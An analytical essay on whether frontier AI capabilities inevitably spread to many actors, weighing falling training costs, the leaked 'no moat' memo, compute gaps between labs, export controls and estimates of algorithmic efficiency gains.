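# Will frontier AI capability inevitably spread to many actors?

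## What the argument says and what it would take to prove it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, whether or not they have been released. In late 2026 a handful of companies build them, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead. Other developers, the strongest of them Chinese, follow some months behind and let anyone download their models. People disagree about how long an ability stays with the company that first develops it. One common view is that it cannot stay there long, because costs fall, methods leak and somebody publishes a comparable model, so many people and organisations soon have access to abilities that only a leading model had before. Others reply that the need for money, computing power and unwritten skill keeps the number of leaders small.

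Much policy depends on who is right. Some people want to govern dangerous AI through nonproliferation, the approach governments have used for decades to try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It involves controlling materials, knowledge and finished weapons. If AI capability spreads whatever anyone does, such rules will cost a lot and fail. If it spreads slowly, or only to some actors, they might work for long enough to matter.

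People who hold this view use the word "inevitable" themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write about preparing for the time when advanced capabilities "inevitably become widely available". *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by Casper, an MIT researcher who works on AI safeguards, is subtitled "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but still predicted in *Project Glasswing* that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

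### How a model is made and used

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its weights, a huge collection of adjustable numbers. To make a model, a developer has to find good values for these weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other material, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. A frontier run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. This turns a system that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes software or carries out long tasks.

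Researchers call this calculation, and the chips that do it, compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, each of which requires human talent. They note that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold.

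Training produces files that contain the model's weights. Anyone with these files and enough chips can run the model, and answering a query takes far less compute than training did. Most frontier developers keep the files to themselves. Their customers type into a chat window or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which sends queries to the developer's machines and returns the answers. Brookings, in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, calls these models closed because users get responses but never see the inner workings. The developer can charge customers, watch for abuse and cut off access. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the leading American companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success", and that the companies weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

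An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published. As Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, anyone can download and modify it. Some of these models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. The developer cannot see what people then do with them.

### The argument, step by step

Writers on the subject tend to give one or two steps of the argument and leave the rest to the reader. In full it runs like this:

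1. Once some developer has reached a capability, reaching it again gets cheaper over time.
2. The methods behind it become known outside the company that found them.
3. Someone who has the capability publishes the weights or sells access.
4. Nobody can recall published weights.
5. Therefore many actors will have the capability.

The first premise concerns a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability, such as matching a named past model, that doesn't change as the frontier advances. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching it each year by a factor called the efficiency gain. Toner observes in an earlier essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that a task that demands a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. But a capability can become much cheaper and still be too expensive for many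 actors. Konwinski (2026) puts the all-in cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. If that cost were $2 billion, a hundredfold fall would bring it to $20 million, which a mid-sized company could afford but a student could not. The premise doesn't establish how far the cost will fall.

Whether methods become known depends on what kind of knowledge they are. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code and designs, and a stranger can copy it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is skill that people and teams have not written down, or cannot. For example, a bread recipe gives the quantities, times and oven temperature, but a baker learns to tell when dough is too wet, and what to do about it, by making a lot of bread, preferably beside someone more experienced. If training frontier models is at all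 like that, followers with money, chips and permission will still lose time learning the necessary skills, a delay called the tacit brake.

According to the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a few years ago basically everything about pretraining was in public papers, though getting it to work could be "fiddly". The tacit knowledge presumably lies in that fiddly work. Developers now also withhold much more of the codified knowledge, even the exact size of their models. Yet according to the same remarks, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still kept overtaking one another through 2025, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy keeps rivals from catching up.

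The third premise holds only if somebody acts to spread the capability. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that profit gives companies a reason to offer their models to as many customers as possible. But the argument treats selling access and publishing weights as the same act, when they are very different. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By October 2026 it had also set up three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. All of these users have the capability only for as long as Anthropic agrees. Irreversible spread requires published weights, a follower that trains an equivalent model, or theft, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) include among the routes in *Increased Compute Efficiency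 and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. R Street Institute, in *Model Panic*, asks whether restricting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only controls who can get it easily.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Copies of a popular open-weight model sit on private machines in many countries, and no authority could find them all. Pilz and colleagues call the release of a model's parameters irreversible, and Casper says that such models can spread "rapidly and permanently". However, this permanence applies only to the released model. Someone who downloads a 2026 model keeps it for good, but still needs chips to run it and does not gain access to 2027 models by having it.

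### Eventually, within months, to everyone

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often together: that a capability spreads eventually, that it spreads within months, and that it spreads to everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the most general version of the "eventually" claim. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the conjecture that humanity will in time obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. The conjecture gives no date and doesn't specify how many actors will obtain each capability, so it is consistent with a spread over four months or forty years. This makes it nearly impossible to refute and of little use to a government deciding what to do this year.

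"Within months" is an empirical claim about the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That figure describes one field in one year, and it could double by 2028. Measuring the lag from a model's release also leaves out any time the developer had already spent using the model privately.

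"Everyone" includes states, firms with a thousand engineers and individuals with laptops, which all face quite different obstacles. "Having" a capability can mean renting it, holding a copy or being able to build it again. Renting is already very widespread, but only a few companies provide most of the access. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers supply roughly 88% of the AI that American enterprises use in production through APIs. Almost no one can yet build the capability again from scratch.

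In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months", and in the next sentence they treat wide availability as inevitable. These two claims are easy to conflate, and doing so matters little for the essay's purpose, which is to argue for spending on defences. But someone who has to decide whether a two-year delay is achievable, and against whom, needs to distinguish them.

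### Moving and fixed targets

Toner resolves much of the disagreement by distinguishing two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning what the best model can do at the time and who can build it, which changes as models improve. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting together eight chips in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier cluster may contain.

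Misuse by terrorists is a problem of the fixed kind, and Toner uses a thought experiment to show how poorly nuclear controls suit it. In it, the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors would watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

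Pilz and colleagues put the underlying mechanism into a simple model. Let $i$ be the money that a developer spends on training compute, and let $f_t$ be the function that converts money into performance $p$ with the chips and methods of year $t$. Efficiency improves, so

$$p = f_t(i), \qquad f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i).$$

Suppose a capability requires performance $P$. As $f_t$ rises, the smallest budget that reaches $P$ falls, so more actors can afford the capability. This is the access effect. The same rise increases the performance that any given budget buys, including the largest, which is the performance effect. As long as more money buys more performance, the biggest spender stays ahead every year while one follower after another reaches $P$. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last, by which time the investor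 is well beyond it. Older capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay few, and both follow from the same rise in $f_t$.

The bare model assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods and no ceiling on useful performance. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep discoveries private, which widens their lead. A ceiling on useful performance narrows it. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody can be far ahead at that task now. The inequality by itself also does not guarantee that rising efficiency leads to universal access, because what a small budget can achieve may rise every year and still level off below $P$.

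The September 2026 rankings look much as the model predicts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, are closed and the next four are open. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, open models trail by about four months on average.

### The camps

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal Toner criticises, want to keep malicious actors from getting models they could misuse by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. Anthropic, in two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies can secure a commanding lead over China if they tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security published the contrary view that export controls may gain time but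 can no longer determine who leads. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want to use the time before then, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", to build defences. The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published supports the spread and calls for open-weight models in every sector of the economy. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves such models, thinks the leading developers' internal models are far ahead and probably widening their lead, and wants to stop frontier development itself.

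Anthropic predicted in April that the skills of Mythos Preview would soon proliferate. This is compatible with its argument elsewhere for a lasting lead at the frontier, because the prediction concerns a fixed capability.

### What would count as evidence

"Inevitable" is a much stronger word than "likely". It means that a capability would spread even if competent people tried to prevent it. A long run of cases in which capabilities spread while nobody tried very hard to stop them would show that spread is normal, but not that it is inevitable.

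The case for inevitability would be stronger if the cost of a fixed capability kept falling until actors with small budgets could afford it. The lag between leaders and followers would also need to hold steady or shrink, even as frontier training became more expensive, leaders published less and governments restricted chips. If developers cut off distillation and the lag did not grow, that would be strong evidence, because followers would then be catching up through their own work. Success by new teams without veterans of a leading laboratory would be strong evidence for the same reason. Open weights would also need to come from several publishers under different governments, so that no one publisher or government could end the supply by changing its mind.

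The strongest evidence against the argument would be a capability that a leader has had for years and that rivals with enough money and chips have tried and failed to reproduce. A lag between leaders and followers that grows as training becomes more complicated would also count against it. If states or firms kept nuclear weapons, advanced chips or jet engines to themselves for decades after the basic science was public, then "knowledge always gets out" is either false as a general law or irrelevant, and anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain how. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI differs because it has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, but whether chips are such a bottleneck is disputed.

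Matching a leader's score on a public test is weak evidence that a follower has caught up, because the follower may still do worse in real work. A capability can also stay with a few actors because nobody else wants it badly enough or because renting it is cheaper than building it, and neither shows that others could not have built it. The informative cases are those in which a follower wanted the capability and appeared to have the means to build it, whether or not it succeeded.

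## The "no moat" claim and why the leaders have stayed few

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead in AI. It leaked, and in May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the full text for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named Sernau as the author and explained that "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a business from competitors, such as size, patents, a high cost of entry or a well-known brand. In December 2026 *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) still called the memo's title the main argument against the valuations of AI companies.

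Sernau was writing about events of the previous six weeks. In late February Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, or weights, and about a week later somebody leaked them. By the middle of March one developer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Another had shown how to retrain it within hours on a single gaming graphics card. Academics then released chatbots built on LLaMA, including Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, and Koala, which cost $100. When the Koala team asked people to compare Koala's answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

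Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this affordable. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a trained model and adjusts all its weights to suit a new purpose. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is a square table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected table is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $r = 8$, the original table holds 25 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 80,000, about 300 times fewer. Sernau put the saving at up to several thousandfold. He also pointed out that people can stack these corrections. Each one is simple, but the sum of many can be as complex as a full retraining, so he expected outsiders to keep adding cheap improvements to an old model without ever paying for a new one.

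This led to his best-remembered comparison, that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He predicted that small models would overtake giant ones because people can improve them quickly. He also expected that nobody would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, and that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's. He thought secrecy was pointless because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors. He named Meta as the one clear winner, since people around the world were now improving its model for free.

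The $100 figure is misleading, though, because it covers only the correction to LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train. Vicuna's makers also benefited from OpenAI's spending, since they trained Vicuna on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT and posted online. Their evidence that Vicuna had reached "parity" with Bard, Google's chatbot, came from asking another OpenAI model to grade the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect.

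That July the journalist Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about the memo. Hassabis confirmed that it was real, said he had not read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions. He cited Google and DeepMind's past breakthroughs and expected more. He also worried that malicious people who could never build a powerful model might adapt one that somebody else had released. That is a reason to be careful about releasing models, but not evidence that Sernau was wrong. Hassabis had given a better answer earlier in the interview, when he explained why Google had merged its two AI laboratories. He said that AI had entered an engineering phase that demanded huge resources, and that even a company of Google's size had to choose which projects to bet on.

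### The predictions against late 2026

Sernau was right that open models would become good and cheap. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, judged that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. It found that open models were catching up faster in each generation. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

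Sernau was wrong about small models overtaking large ones. In the summer of 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose largest version, at 70 billion parameters, was bigger than any LLaMA model he had described. Cloutier and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, scaling the scores so that the best model of the period got 100 on each. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 39.9. Sernau had called the best open models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". That may have been fair for casual conversation, but the difference was plain on harder questions.

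Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, a very large model with 405 billion parameters. Meta had paid for a new training run to make it. Smaller models also improved a great deal. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about a sixth as many parameters, soon came close to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. But Alibaba had pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes far more computing power than a laptop can supply in an evening.

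The prediction that nobody would pay for closed models has proved badly wrong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue at Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The company's initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, more than any before it (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Its shares rose 17% on the first day (AP, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026).

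Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the accounting. Ortutay describes it as unprofitable under standard rules. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion paper loss to the rising value of notes convertible into shares, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Either way, customers have spent billions on restricted models when they could have downloaded others for free.

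Open models have not eclipsed OpenAI either, although its position is less secure than it was. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, sees it as caught in a "down-round trap" and threatened by other giant companies. A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one. Cloutier and colleagues blame Meta's Llama 4 for ending a run of enthusiasm for open models in 2025. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, but it later said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

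Sernau's view of secrecy has held up better. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

### Keeping customers and keeping rivals out

The memo treats two kinds of protection as one. A commercial moat keeps customers from leaving, while a capability barrier keeps others from building the product at all. A famous cola has a moat but hardly any barrier, since plenty of companies can make a decent cola. Memory chips are closer to the reverse, because very few companies can make advanced ones but buyers will switch suppliers to save money.

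Anthropic's revenue is excellent evidence against Sernau's claim about paying customers, but much weaker evidence that others can't build what Anthropic builds. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. One reason they give is that Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the programming tool Claude Code. Those products are a moat. They also say that public tests are a poor guide to real work, partly because developers can train for them. If that is right, Kimi K3 has matched Fable's score but not its ability, which suggests there is also a barrier to building an equally capable model, and revenue figures can't distinguish that barrier from the moat.

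There are signs that the moats are shallow. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was considered disappointing for the company. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking several of its models just as OpenAI released an impressive one. Hassabis's account of 2022 also suggests that the moats are shallow. He recalled that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had language models of roughly similar ability when ChatGPT took off, and that its popularity surprised everyone, probably including OpenAI. Several companies had already overcome the barriers to entry by then, but none had much protection from the others.

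Nicolas accepts the critics' point that any single model is a commodity whose price will fall towards zero. He thinks the laboratories make their money by staying ahead, so each has to replace its best model before it loses its value. If he is right, the number of leaders depends on how many companies can afford to keep replacing their models.

### The rising price of the frontier

Sernau focused on the cost of improving a model that somebody else has trained. He paid little attention to the cost of training the next one, which has been climbing steeply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and they expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The estimate covers the energy for the final training run and a share of the hardware's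 price, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At that growth rate, a company that could just afford a frontier run in 2023 would need about 43 times as much money for one in 2026.

Estimates of the current price vary, partly because people count different things. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a frontier run cost about $500 million at the start of 2026. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a figure of $1.5 billion. Konwinski's figure of billions, mentioned earlier, includes all costs.

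Many people thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had disproved all this in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at a reported training cost of under $6 million. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in one day. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats R1 as a "structural refutation" of the idea that high costs protect the leaders. It contrasts the $6 million with an April 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

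The forecast does look too high. If Bengio and colleagues are right about $500 million, frontier runs cost a tenth of Amodei's lower figure. But R1 is poor evidence that the frontier is cheap. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) quotes Hassabis calling the $6 million claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He runs a competitor, but Epoch AI also thinks that many claims about R1's cheapness were overstated. It estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. That saving is large, but much smaller than the difference between $6 million and several billion. OpenAI had also shown a preview of o1 four months before R1 came out, so R1 reached a fixed capability for less money, as the access effect predicts.

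The leaders' spending since then suggests they did not take R1 as a reason to economise. According to Ortutay, Anthropic has signed deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it in the next twelve months. The $70 billion would pay for 140 training runs at $500 million each, so most of it must go on other things, chiefly serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI describes the data centres American cloud companies are building in 2026 as a larger programme than the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks, with single sites costing tens of billions of dollars.

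Here the moat and the barrier begin to reinforce each other. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the flotation and, by Mowshowitz's count, still had $131 billion of it. Investors supply this much money because customers pay for the best model, and the money buys the compute for the next one. A lab that gives its models away can also attract investors, but it has more trouble showing them where the revenue will come from.

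It is unclear how long costs can keep rising. If a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and the price keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, one run in 2030 would cost about $225 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic raised in the largest flotation ever. *Memory Scarcity* assumes slower growth and projects $18 billion, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. In the same scenario, the cost of matching the previous frontier by building on open models falls to a few million dollars. The result resembles the car market, with a few luxury makers at the top and cheap, adequate models for everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that keeping pace takes reinvestment that compounds every year and know-how that money alone does not buy.

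This barrier lasts only while the leaders keep spending. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut back sharply if their investments don't bring in enough revenue. Progress at the frontier would then slow, and followers could catch up without spending at the leaders' earlier rate.

Even renting the best models may get harder for people with small budgets. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price per token generally falls, but the cost of getting record performance on difficult tests has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best results take far more tokens. If that continues, frontier performance could become affordable only to organisations with large budgets, although any given level of performance would still get cheaper.

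### The compute gap between laboratories

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers of open models, combined. OpenAI outspent the two by an even larger margin.

Most of a laboratory's compute goes on experiments. Researchers have to find out which ideas work, and which of those still work in a much larger model, before they risk the money on a final training run. The "no moat" argument depends partly on whether copiers can skip these experiments, as they might hope to. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy the leaders' results.

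Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains help poorer laboratories catch up only if they benefit followers more than leaders. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Some factors favour followers. Scarcity pushes laboratories to be inventive, and DeepSeek has produced some admired methods, while a company about to spend a fortune on one run has good reason to avoid risky ideas. Other factors favour leaders. Testing ideas takes compute, some innovations save more compute as models get bigger, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying helps both sides, since the leaders can read whatever the followers publish. Epoch AI thinks that distillation favours followers and may narrow the gap severalfold, but doubts that this is enough to close it.

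A tenfold gap sounds crushing, but a rough calculation shows why followers can be so poor and yet only months behind. Suppose a follower trains its models with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods, and both increase their compute at the same rate. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, and that better methods make each unit of compute go perhaps 3 times further. Together these multiply the effective size of a run by 15 a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after $t$ years, where

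$$15^{t} = 10, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} \approx 0.85,$$

which is about ten months. The range that Bengio and colleagues give for better methods, 2 to 6 times a year, puts the answer between eight and twelve months.

The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index is shorter than this calculation implies. Followers may be gaining from distillation, or scoring better on tests than they do in real work, or the best of them may have more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu. The calculation is also only a guide because it applies a gap in total spending to each training run. It does show that keeping up depends heavily on the follower's compute continuing to grow. If export controls froze that compute, the follower could improve only through better methods, and the leader would pull away.

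Epoch AI also thinks the gap could close. China could learn to make competitive AI chips in large numbers. Its companies can also rent compute from cloud providers abroad, or smuggle in chips that American rules forbid them to buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production quickly. It is much less sure about later years, which depend on how strictly the American government controls chips and how much the Chinese government is willing to spend. Meanwhile, the leaders may use their own best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

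Few actors can take these routes. Building a chip industry takes a state, and renting or smuggling enough chips for a frontier run still takes billions of dollars. Success would probably bring several Chinese companies level with the American leaders, which would matter greatly to both governments, but a university or a mid-sized firm still could not train a frontier model.

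## How the cost of a fixed capability falls

A university that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to train one that matches an older model, if it waits long enough. How long it must wait depends on how quickly the cost falls. Pilz and colleagues' model, outlined earlier, splits this fall in cost into two parts that researchers can measure separately.

A developer's money goes through two conversions. Hardware price-performance, $f_h$, turns an investment of $i$ dollars into a budget of $b$ calculations. Algorithmic efficiency, $f_a$, turns those calculations into performance $p$. Researchers usually count better training data here as well as better algorithms. Putting the two together gives

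$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Suppose that in one year, the number of calculations chips can do per dollar grows by a factor of $h$, and better methods cut the calculations needed for the same result by a factor of $a$. The cost of a fixed level of performance then falls by a factor of $g = h \times a$, called the efficiency gain.

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, about 200 times less. Pilz and colleagues also report that calculations per dollar doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the calculations needed for 93% accuracy every nine months. Over four years, better chips would therefore cut the cost by a factor of 4 and better methods by a factor of about 40, or 160 together, which is close to the actual fall. GPT-3, a language model,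 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The yearly factor $g$ is about 3.8 for the image classifier and 3.2 for GPT-3.

If $g$ is 4, the access effect lets a follower match last year's performance for a quarter of the price. The performance effect lets a leader with the same budget build a model that would previously have cost four times as much.

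Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean what a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and "capability" to mean what the model can do in the world, such as writing working software. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear suddenly, so a developer with a slight lead in performance may for a while be the only one to have it. In zero-sum contests such as automated trading, even a slight lead can be worth a lot. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", and expect it to be short.

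### How fast chips and methods improve

Epoch AI measured progress in chips by dividing the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), a rate at which it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which chips don't reach in real training runs.

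Progress in methods is harder to measure, because models differ in their compute, their methods and the tests they have taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They gave each model a capability $C$ and each test a difficulty, and fitted these numbers so that the difference between them predicted the model's score. They then related capability to training compute $F$:

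$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. To estimate $k$ they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them generations of Meta's Llama. The average $k$ was 0.168 and $\Delta b$ was 0.297, so compute needs fell about sixfold a year. But each family contains just four models, and the answer depends heavily on which one supplies $k$. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

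Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured the access effect more directly. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The estimates range from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, and some rest on two or three models.

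One critic suspected that later models looked efficient only because two earlier ones, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used so much compute for their capability. Scher removed both, and the critic withdrew the point when the median stayed at 16, though the average dropped to 44. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and newer models are more likely to "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2 and 200.

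Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. Few developers disclose how much compute they use, especially for post-training. Ho also concedes that one of his earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods. Quite different approaches still all point to a fall of several times a year, as Bengio and colleagues also report, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

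### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the time it takes to fall from $C$ to a budget $B$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}.$$

With $g = 4$, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million after $\ln 1000 / \ln 4$, or about five, years and $1,000 after another five. A $g$ of 4 is on the cautious side because, if chips improve by 49% a year, better methods need to contribute a factor of only 2.7. The table combines the same chip trend with higher and lower estimates for methods.

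| Yearly gain from methods | $g$, with chips included | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bottom of Epoch AI's interval) | 3 | 6.3 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 9 | 3.2 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 15 | 2.6 |
| 16 (Scher's median) | 24 | 2.2 |
| 50 (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 75 | 1.6 |

Estimates of how fast methods improve differ enormously, but they change the time it takes for the price to fall to $1 million by less than five years, because that time depends on the logarithm of $g$. Even if methods stopped improving, better chips alone would bring the price down to $1 million in about 17 years, provided that the chip trend held and anyone could buy the chips.

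Followers' distance from the frontier also depends on what the leaders spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending grows 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, so 3.5 is a fair middle figure. With $g = 4$, a leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows $3.5 \times 4 = 14$ times a year. As in the previous section's calculation, a follower who always spends a tenth as much trails by about ten months ($\ln 10 / \ln 14 \approx 0.87$ years).

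A follower whose budget stays fixed does much worse. Its effective compute grows only 4 times a year, so after $t$ years its best model matches what the leader had

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 14} + t\left(1 - \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 14}\right) \approx 0.87 + 0.47\,t$$

years earlier. The lag grows by almost half a year every year, and after three years it is about 28 months. This follower's models nevertheless get better all the time, and it will in the end reach any fixed capability that the leader has today.

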